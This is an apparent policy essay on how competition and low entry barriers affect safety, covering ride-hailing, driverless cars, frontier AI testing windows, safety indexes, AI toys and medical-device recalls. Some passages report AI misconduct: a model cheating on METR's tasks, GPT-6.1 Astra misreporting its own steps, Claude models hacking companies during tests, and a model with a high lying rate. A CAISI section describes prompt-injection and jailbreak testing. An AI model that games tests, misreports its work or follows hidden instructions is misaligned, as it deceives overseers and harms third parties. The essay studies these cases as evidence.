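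Even the overall rise in deaths is in dispute. *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and Davis, 2021) used Uber's monthly counts of trips that began in each neighbourhood, and found that ride-hailing had reduced alcohol-related road deaths by 6.1 percent and all road deaths by 4.0 percent. A later version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), put the fall in all road deaths at 5.4 percent in the areas where ride-hailing operates.

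Anderson and Davis argue that launch dates are a poor measure of how much people use a service. Uber's presence explained only 3 percent of the variation in ridership, since a launch might bring thousands of trips to one neighbourhood and hardly any to another. When they used launch dates instead of trips, some of their eight estimates showed rises and others showed falls, and none was statistically significant.

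This criticism is fair but doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Measuring ridership badly would normally push an estimate towards zero, but Barrios and colleagues found a clear increase in deaths. They also found that deaths rose with the number of Google searches for Uber and Lyft, a rough measure of use. The studies also compared different places. Anderson and Davis looked only at neighbourhoods that eventually had Uber trips, while Barrios and colleagues included many cities that ride-hailing never reached.

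Trip data can mislead because ridership may grow fastest in neighbourhoods where deaths would have fallen anyway, for instance as richer residents with newer cars move in. Comparisons based on launch dates are less prone to this problem, because the companies seem to have picked cities by population and income rather than accident trends. Uber also decided which data to release, although it did not pay for the study. On present evidence, ride-hailing may have raised or lowered road deaths by a few percent.

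Whichever study is right, many of the people at risk never used the service. In a 2014 survey, 43 leading economists all agreed that consumers would gain if Uber and Lyft could compete with taxis under equal safety rules but without limits on prices or routes. None mentioned possible harm to anyone else.

### Driverless cars in Arizona and California

Arizona and California look like a natural experiment on entry rules for self-driving cars. From 2015, Arizona let companies test the cars without a special permit if a safety driver sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. From March 2018, a company could also run cars with nobody inside if it declared that they met certain legal and safety conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public use. A second agency, the California Public Utilities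 Commission, decides whether a company may carry paying passengers.

The second approval can come months after the first. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the DMV approved the company's expansion into more of California, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission gave its approval nearly nine months later, on 14 August 2026, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Some of that time passed before Waymo submitted its safety plan, dated January 2026.

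The first well-known accident seems to favour California's approach. In December 2016, Uber refused to apply for a Californian testing permit, and the DMV revoked the registrations of its self-driving cars. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where one struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Federal investigators found that the software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They criticised Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's lack of oversight.

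However, Uber had given in and obtained a Californian permit in 2017, so its cars were also on the road in the stricter state. California did not have to examine how well the software recognised pedestrians before permitting tests with a safety driver, so the accident could have happened in San Francisco.

California still had a serious accident in October 2023, when a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car hit her, stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Both Californian agencies had approved Cruise's service. Three weeks after the accident, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. California's permits gave officials a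 clear way to stop Cruise, but Arizona's governor had also suspended Uber's testing, eight days after the death in Tempe.

Waymo has by far the longest record of driverless operation. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but that its crash rate per million miles has been falling. As with ride-hailing, more driving can raise the total number of accidents even if each mile is safer.

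A good average safety record can hide a specific weakness. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them the following May, after its cars had driven into closed construction zones. It then recalled 3,871 vehicles, its sixth recall according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, attributes the problem to software that either failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

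Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways in July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. But in the autumn, three cars still entered a closed construction area on a California freeway, and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the fault. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

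The DMV still allowed Waymo to operate on ordinary streets. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that new rules adopted in April had given the DMV the power to impose such targeted restrictions. A regulator that can only suspend a permit or leave it in place may hesitate to act on a fault that affects a small part of a generally safe service.

Waymo's case also shows why the two states are hard to compare. Its cars had driven into construction zones in both Arizona and California because they ran the same software in both states. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that when California imposed its ban, Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market, so the decision also affected riders in Phoenix. If strict rules in one state make cars safer in both, a comparison between the states will miss the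 benefit.

### Why a few firms cannot show what a rule does

Even without such spillovers, three companies would be far too few to show whether a strict rule reduces accidents. Suppose the rule has no effect, and every company has a 20 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year. With one company in each state, there is a 16 percent chance that the company in the lenient state has an accident and the one in the strict state does not. Anyone who saw only that result might blame the lenient rule.

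Suppose the strict rule does halve the risk, from 20 to 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 200 companies in each state. Counting miles instead of companies doesn't solve the problem, because Waymo's 270 million miles provide a lot of evidence about Waymo but still come from one company with one set of engineers and managers.

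Companies also choose where to operate. Uber went to Arizona because it did not want to apply for a permit, and a company that resists a simple permit may be careless in other ways. Arizona would then have more accidents even if its rules did not make any company less careful. In New York, Bennett and colleagues studied thousands of garages under one set of rules, so they could check whether the effect of competition disappeared where garages had nothing to gain from cheating.

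The same difficulty applies to frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. One serious accident under a lenient law, or a year without one under a strict law, would be very weak evidence about either law. A regulator can learn more by investigating how an accident happened, and whether the rule would have prevented it, than by counting accidents in each place.

### What buyers want and what they can see

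Competition rewards firms for giving buyers what they want and can recognise. Its effect on safety therefore depends on whether buyers want safe products and can tell them from dangerous ones.

| Case | Did buyers want safety? | Could they judge it? | What came with easier entry or more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody tests | Yes, they wanted accurate results | Hardly at all | Many poor tests |
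| Emissions checks | Often not, since a strict test cost them money | Yes, a garage's leniency was easy to notice | More lenient tests |
| Software patches | Yes | Partly, once a flaw became public | Faster patches in one study; in browsers, slower ones when the market was less concentrated |
| Ride-hailing | Yes for themselves, less so for pedestrians | Poorly | More driving; the effect on deaths is disputed |
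| Driverless cars | Yes for themselves, less so for others on the road | Partly, from reports of crashes and recalls | Too few firms to tell |

Being able to judge a product's safety helps only if buyers want the safe one. Drivers in New York could tell which garages were lenient, and this made matters worse because they used the knowledge to avoid strict ones. Publishing each garage's pass rate might have helped them find the most lenient one. Buyers of antibody tests, by contrast, wanted accurate tests and lacked only the information to identify them, so publishing each test's accuracy would have helped.

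The best evidence for this explanation is the comparison among customers in the emissions study. They all faced the same garages, rules and prices, but competition between garages changed the results only for customers who were likely to leave and whose cars were easy to pass. Comparisons between industries are much weaker evidence, because antibody tests and web browsers differ in many ways besides what their buyers want and know.

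Weak enforcement could explain some of the same results. In the two cases where standards clearly suffered, authorities did little to stop poor work. The FDA did not review antibody tests before sale, and few New York garages lost their licences. Buyers who want leniency may do no harm if inspectors catch the firms that offer it. Browser makers also faced little official checking, but independent researchers and attackers kept looking for flaws and exposed companies that were slow to fix them.

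AI developers' business customers usually want accuracy, but a hospital buying an AI medical device may be as unable to judge its accuracy as someone buying an antibody test in April 2020. Other customers want leniency. Someone who wants help with a fraud, for example, would prefer the model that refuses least, and can find it by trying several in an afternoon. Competing for that person rewards leniency, as it does when inspection stations compete for the owner of a car that ought to fail.

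## Assessing the safety record of rapidly released AI systems

Leading AI developers often give outside testers only days with a new model, and some have published safety reports late or not at all. Both practices are well documented. The evidence that competition caused them is much weaker, and almost no evidence directly links lower barriers to entry to harm from released AI systems. Each piece of evidence therefore needs two grades, one for how well it shows that something happened and one for how well it shows that competition caused it.

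The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that firms investing heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that a firm that delays a release for more testing could lose customers to a less cautious rival. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the report with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

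Bengio and colleagues' finding is about incentives, and the works they cite for it are mainly game-theory models of races and arguments such as Askell and colleagues', not measurements of how firms changed their testing when a rival appeared. They also say that too few incidents are reported to judge how well safety practices work or how consistently firms follow them. Nobody can yet say, therefore, how much harm any cuts in testing have done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that competition does not always reduce safety, so its effects have to be established in each setting.

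### How long outside testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given testers just days to assess the risks of its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months to assess GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

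Published documents give a fuller record. The dates in the table come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which draws on testers' reports and system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Because miclchen used an AI model to help compile the list and only spot-checked it, individual entries could be wrong.

| Model | Launch | Outside testers | Time documented |
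|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Many experts | OpenAI began recruiting them about 7 months before launch |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Many experts | About 2.5 months before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, 3 weeks according to METR |
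| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The documented testing times fell from months to days during 2024, partly because the first two figures cover whole programmes with many testers, while the later ones each cover a single organisation's work. The times have not kept falling. In METR's work on OpenAI's models, which is the best like-for-like series, they went from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5 and then two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

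Competition would explain the drop in testing time, since OpenAI had far more serious competitors in late 2024 than when it was preparing GPT-4. But developers also began releasing models more often, and a model that differs little from the last one may need less testing. A developer that releases two models a year and tests each for ten weeks does 20 weeks of testing in total, the same as one that releases ten models and tests each for two weeks.

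The list probably makes the industry look more careful than it is, because it includes only models whose developers or testers disclosed a testing time. A developer that gave outsiders no early access would not appear on it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. Among the recent models, GPT-5 came closest to this standard. METR received it exactly four weeks before launch, although its evaluation took three weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also finds that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch.

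*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) explains that extra time would let testers design tests for a particular model, then debug and repeat them. It acknowledges that extra time also takes up the developer's staff time and can interfere with its release schedule. Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of how a short window limits testing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version 12 days before launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

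Testing is limited by the quality of the tests as well as by time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined by how long the task takes a person. The model cheated so often that the result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable, and another month with the same tests might not have helped. In Choi and colleagues' model, waiting is worthwhile only if the tests catch enough unsafe products.

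Outside testers are also not fully independent. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report and could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review led to no changes it considered problematic, but warns against treating such an evaluation as formal oversight.

There is strong evidence that testing windows are short, but the evidence that rivalry shortened them is weak because it rests on timing and on what insiders told journalists. A recent pledge may provide a better test. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both promised to give outside evaluators early access, according to Hindustan Times. If rivalry kept the windows short, a promise by both firms should lengthen them more than a promise by one.

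### Late and missing safety reports

Safety reports are easier to track than testing because anyone can check whether a report came out on launch day. The clearest lapse is xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025. According to Nolan (2025), xAI said it had tested the model internally but gave no details at the time.

The next month, xAI published a safety policy with an unusually clear limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI defended the release by saying the model was designed for coding. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that the breach went largely unnoticed until AI Lab Watch,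 a watchdog, pointed it out.

Established firms have had lapses too. Model Republic describes how Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning system, and relied on its predecessor's safety evaluation. Google said additional tests had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, which suggests that Deep Think users had already been using a new model.

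In February 2026, a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and may therefore have violated California's AI safety law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Fortune (2026) described the model as part of an attempt to regain the lead in AI coding, so a competitive motive is plausible. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a similar complaint from the Midas Project, which said that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control. Both are allegations, not findings by a court or regulator.

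These cases are strong evidence that firms sometimes release a model before its safety report, but they cannot show how often, because watchdogs publicise missing reports and have little reason to write about those published on time. The rate also depends on the total number of releases, since four lapses would be 40 percent of ten releases but only 4 percent of a hundred. To link lapses to rivalry, a researcher would also need to show that they are more common soon after a competitor's release.

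### Releases held back for safety

Competition does not always override caution. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not reliably stay within the limits users had set or describe its own work accurately enough, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and found it less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026).

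The decision is good evidence that a firm in a close race can still hold back. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after several security incidents, and it gave up less than it might seem because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. Competition may even have favoured caution, since a model that misreports its own work annoys paying customers.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is harder to explain by customer demand. Earlier in 2026, the company said it would not release the model publicly because it was too good at finding hidden software flaws, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. Most of the people at risk were not Anthropic's customers. The company released a public version several months later.

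Governments caused other delays. In June 2026, the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by imposing export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). These delays are weak evidence of what the companies would have done on their own, so they should be counted separately from the companies' own decisions.

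A formal arrangement could make such delays routine. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) describes a voluntary framework expected to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. If every leading developer took part, none would fall behind the others by waiting.

The number of known cancellations is a minimum, since a firm can drop a model without telling anyone. KBC calls the GPT-6.1 Astra decision rare, but it may be rare only for such decisions to become public.

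Delaying a release also doesn't prevent harm during testing, as the Hugging Face hack showed. In the same month, July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests that lacked the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. According to Gioino (2026) in *'We can't trust them completely'*, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI concludes from such incidents that developers' published tests may not reflect how they use their models.

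### Do newer developers score worse?

The broadest comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas. The overall score is an average, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0. The institute did not publish the founding years in the table or relate them to the scores.

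| Developer | Founded | Overall score | Grade for current harms | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | 1.32 | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.88 | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 0.87 | C− | No |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | D− | No |
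| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | F | No |

The three youngest companies have the three lowest scores. If age had nothing to do with the scores, this would happen about one time in 84. Country does not explain the pattern, since one is American, one Chinese and one French. Anthropic is the obvious exception, because it was founded only two years before them and scored highest.

Survey participation could instead explain the scores. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores, which would happen by chance once in 126 times. Answering gave the experts more evidence, and participation is itself one of the 37 indicators. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not answer. The institute admits that it can be hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A secretive company would get a low score whether or not it had good safeguards.

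Most of the grades in the index are for documents and procedures. The grade for current harms comes closest to measuring results, drawing on safety benchmarks, the strength of safeguards and publicly reported incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than Meta on current harms, although Meta's overall score was higher.

Ratings also depend on the choice of criteria. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be controlled. A critic could regard this as a policy position rather than a safety practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that it judged companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture. China also relies more on regulation. To reduce this problem, experts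 for the 2026 edition received a summary of Chinese rules, but companies are still marked down for having no published safety framework.

Government testers avoid some of these difficulties by testing the model itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined an open-weight model from a newer developer in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The results were mixed:

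- **Malicious hacking requests.** CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly harmful purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers added publicly known tricks for getting round a model's refusals.
- **Building attacks step by step.** In ten tasks that asked the model to turn a known flaw into a working attack, without stating a malicious purpose, GLM-5.2 never refused. Each task ran for up to 300 messages.
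- **Sensitive biology questions.** GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models.
- **Hijacking.** Testers hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to make the model work for an attacker. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also withstood more custom-made attacks than other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American ones.

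Moonshot's Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, did no better at refusing. In a joint evaluation by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, it helped with both attack development and offensive hacking operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These results are hard to interpret mainly because CAISI tested products as users would find them. The American models had extra filters run by their developers. The open-weight models had only their built-in safeguards, because someone who downloads one gets no outside filter. The comparison is fair for judging what a criminal could use, but it is a poor measure of how carefully Z.ai trained its model, since nobody knows how the American models would have done without their filters.

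The refusal rates for open-weight models are also a best case, because anyone who runs the model can alter it to remove the refusals. Careful training therefore protects against casual misuse more than against a skilled attacker.

The danger of a model that complies with harmful requests also depends on its capabilities. On a test of building attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, compared with 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI switched off the American models' filters for this test to measure their full ability. GLM-5.2 was less capable than these unfiltered models, though it complied with harmful requests more often than the versions available to the public.

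Revenue is another confound, because a company may have a small safety team for lack of money rather than because it has many rivals. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, while Anthropic took in more than 150 times as much in the first half of 2026.

Open weights make outside testing easier because evaluators can download a model and test it without the developer's permission. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models done in partnership with the companies, and tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models done with no company involvement. However, testing without permission can start only after the weights are released, when everyone else can download the model too.

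There is fairly strong evidence that some new developers' models have weaker safeguards, but only weak evidence that being new or facing many rivals is the cause, because the newer developers in these tests are mostly also Chinese, poorer and committed to open weights. Running CAISI's tests on Amazon's Ergo would help separate these explanations, since it is an open-weight model from a rich American company. If it refused no more often than GLM-5.2, open weights would look like a better explanation than inexperience or lack of money.

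### Toys, companions and published agents

Firms that build on other people's models have released some plainly unsafe products. In each case below, the product's maker could have prevented the failure, but the model's provider could have prevented only one.

In November 2025, the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund published tests of AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. A teddy bear called Kumma, made by FoloToy and running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail. Its safeguards weakened as conversations got longer. FoloToy could have found this by having staff talk to the bear for an hour before selling it. OpenAI could have checked how a company selling to children was using its model, but it cut off FoloToy's access only after the tests became public.

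In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that Replika, a companion app made by Luka, claimed to exclude children but did not check users' ages. The authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. No model provider could have fixed this failure, even with a better-behaved model, because whoever runs the accounts is responsible for checking ages.

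In November 2025, the independent developer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers with a model of their choice. The US National Vulnerability Database records a serious flaw in versions before 2026.1.29. Opening a malicious link could make the program send an attacker the secret token that controls the agent. The flaw was in OpenClaw's own code, so the companies supplying the models could not have prevented it. Steinberger fixed it in January 2026, but every user then had to install the update.

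These cases are strong evidence that small makers release products with basic faults, but they don't show that small makers do so more often than large ones. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google face a growing number of lawsuits claiming that their chatbots encouraged self-harm by users who later died by suicide. The cases also don't show the effect of competition, since a hobbyist with no competitors could also forget to check a link.

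### Early recalls of AI medical devices

The safety of AI medical devices is better documented than that of AI toys or agents because the FDA publishes both approvals and recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6 percent, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause, in 109 recalls, was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

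About 43 percent of the recalls of AI medical devices came within a year of authorisation, and most involved devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning tests of performance on patients or their data. Most AI medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This usually requires no new trial on patients, which lowers the barrier to entry but may let through faults that a trial would have caught.

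The early timing of the recalls is limited evidence that risk is higher early in a device's life, because most AI devices were new. A device authorised ten months ago can't have been recalled in its third year. If makers had released devices at a steady pace over four years, and every device had the same risk of recall in every month, about 44 percent of recalls would still fall within a device's first year, almost exactly the share in the study. To show that the risk is higher early on, a researcher would have to divide the number of recalls at each age by the number of devices that had reached that age.

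The study also found that companies listed on a stock exchange made about 53 percent of the devices but accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls, at least eight times as many per device as other companies. This makes it harder to attribute the recalls mainly to newcomers. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly might be one reason for the difference. But listed companies also tend to sell more units of each device, so a fault is more likely to be noticed, and they may have more staff to look for and report faults.

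The study provides little direct evidence about time to market, because it measures how long a device had been authorised before its recall, not how long its maker spent developing and testing it. It is good evidence that devices with little clinical testing reach patients and that some then fail. Its account of whether haste or rivalry caused the failures is a reasonable guess.

### Reading incident counts

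A count of incidents can make the more careful company look worse. In September 2026, OpenAI was investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mother Jones. A rival that reported three would not necessarily be safer, because it might have fewer users or might not have looked for incidents.

Three adjustments make counts easier to compare. The figures below are invented, and each adjustment changes the answer.

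| | Established assistant | New assistant | Which looks worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents recorded in a month | 200 | 10 | Established, by 20 times |
| Conversations in the month | 1,000 million | 20 million | |
| Recorded incidents per million conversations | 0.2 | 0.5 | New, by 2.5 times |
| Share of incidents that anyone records | 40% | 10% | |
| Estimated incidents per million conversations | 0.5 | 5 | New, by 10 times |
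| The same estimate for each product's first three months | 4 | 5 | New, by 1.25 times |

Dividing incident counts by usage is the easiest step, but the unit of usage has to suit the harm. Conversations are a reasonable unit for a chatbot that gives bad advice. For an agent that works unattended, hours of operation or actions taken would be better, because one request can set off thousands of actions.

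Incomplete reporting is harder to adjust for, because nobody has a list of unrecorded incidents. Comparing two separate lists can provide an estimate of the total. Suppose a regulator knows of 40 incidents and journalists know of 30, with 12 on both lists. The regulator has found 12 of the journalists' 30, or 40 percent. If it finds the same share of all incidents, its 40 imply a total of about 100. This estimate is probably too low, because both lists are likely to include serious incidents and miss minor ones.

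Whether to compare products of the same age depends on the purpose. A customer choosing an assistant today should compare current rates, and the new one's is ten times worse. Someone asking whether entrants are more careless than incumbents were at the same stage should compare their first three months, when the difference is small. The total still matters to bystanders, as it does with driverless cars.

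Counting a rude answer and a hacked company as one incident each hides the difference that matters most, which is severity. It is better to define a narrow type of incident in advance, such as an agent entering another organisation's computers without permission, and count only that.

### A study that could identify the effect

A convincing study would start with an event that made entry easier for some AI products and not for others, as cloud computing did for start-ups. For example, a developer might release a free speech model that works well in Polish and Turkish but badly in Greek and Hungarian. Makers of Polish and Turkish voice assistants would then face new rivals, while makers of Greek and Hungarian ones would not.

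Researchers would give every assistant the same safety test 30 days after its release, without telling the firms what the test contained. They would also record how long each firm had tested its product. If the failure rate rose from 20 to 25 percent for the first two languages and stayed at 20 percent for the others, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points.

The new speech model might itself be less safe, which would produce the same result even if competition had no effect. The most informative firms are therefore the incumbents that kept their old model, because the new model's faults could not explain it if they also began to test less after rivals arrived. Another check comes from the New York emissions study, in which garages with no customers to lose did not respond to nearby rivals. If competition is the cause, assistants that companies build only for their own staff should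 not change either.

The study would also have to record the number of new rivals and how much market share early firms kept. Without this data, researchers could not tell whether firms hurried because they had more competitors or because being first had become more valuable.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 20 to 25 percent, a study would need about 2,100 products in each of four groups (affected and unaffected languages, each before and after the event), assuming that products fail independently. Detecting a rise to 30 percent would take about 540 per group. Automated tests could cover that many apps, perhaps with more languages. There are too few frontier developers to study this way.

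The government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 suddenly removed a leading firm's best models from the market, which should have given OpenAI less reason to hurry. This was close to an experiment on how competition affects release speed at the frontier, but the government also limited OpenAI's next release that month, so either action could have caused any delay. Detailed records of OpenAI's plans before the suspension might still show which tests it added and why.

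No known published study has measured how entry or rivalry affects the safety of released AI by comparing developers who faced a change in competition with developers who did not. Fernández Domingos and Han studied people playing a game for small prizes, and the comparisons of real developers do not involve such a change. A study of downstream products looks feasible, and app stores already hold many of the launch dates and usage figures it would need.

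## Choosing rules that reduce harm without closing the market

Governments have to write rules for AI before anyone has run such a study. They can still choose sensible rules if they identify the cause of the harm, because a rule that fixes one problem may not fix another. If buyers want a safe product but can't tell which ones are safe, as with the antibody tests, publishing test results may be enough, and it costs new companies little. If the product harms people other than the buyer, informing buyers won't prevent the harm, and the maker needs another reason to be careful.

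To discourage rivals from releasing too early, Choi and colleagues suggest combining two remedies. Liability, set by the formula from their single-firm case, makes early release unprofitable for the firms as a group when it is bad for society. Reducing the reward for being first, or the similarity between firms' models, then aligns each firm's interest with the group's. For example, a rule that let customers take their history and settings to a competing assistant would shrink the reward for being first and make entry easier. Choi and colleagues warn that governments may have few tools of this kind. If so, direct rules based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be justified.

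### Approval before sale

Pre-market approval suits irreversible harms that a review can detect. Its biggest drawback is that some useful products never reach the market, and the best-known attempt to measure that loss concerns American drugs. From 1938, drugmakers had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that a drug worked.

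Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that about 42 new drugs a year reached the US market between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the pattern before 1962 to predict how many would have appeared without the 1962 drug law, and attributed nearly all of the fall to the law. Patients wasted less money on useless drugs, but this benefit was much smaller than the harm from having fewer new drugs. Peltzman estimated that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on all their drug purchases.

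Later work found that the law caused less of the decline in drug innovation. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules at the time. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something other than American law, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, must explain much of the decline. The remaining difference implies that the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug.

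Peltzman also judged drugs' usefulness largely by what doctors and patients bought, which works only if they soon notice that a drug does nothing. An official review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 casts doubt on that assumption. By 1984, the review had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, although doctors had prescribed many of them for years.

Peltzman's study measures the cost of requiring proof that a drug works, in addition to a safety check that already existed. It supports the warning in Thierer's *Why Innovation Matters and How to Get More of It* (2022) about the "unseen costs" of innovations that people never get to try. It is not evidence against the safety check, which had kept thalidomide off the American market.

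An example shows how large a harm has to be before approval is worth these costs. Suppose a good product provides $100 million a year in benefits for ten years, while 5 percent of products are dangerous and do only harm. A review takes one of those ten years and catches 80 percent of the dangerous products. The delay costs $95 million per product on average, and 4 percent of reviews catch a dangerous product. The review is therefore worthwhile only if a dangerous product would do more than about $2.4 billion of harm before its maker could stop it. If the review also leads firms to abandon one product in ten, the harm has to exceed about $4.4 billion.

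Requiring approval before release is easiest to justify for a few very capable open-weight models. If one of them helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, its developer could not recall it, and the harm could be far greater than a faulty website would do before its owner fixed it. But many newcomers build on these models, so requiring approval could also make it harder to enter the market. The regulator could reduce this effect by paying for the review itself, since a $5 million fee that Google could easily afford could stop a start-up.

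### Checks that loosen with experience

Staged approval lets a firm start selling early under close supervision, which loosens as evidence builds up. Utah began such a pilot on 5 October 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Nolla Health's AI system may prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of creams and other skin products. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each decision after the AI has made it. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

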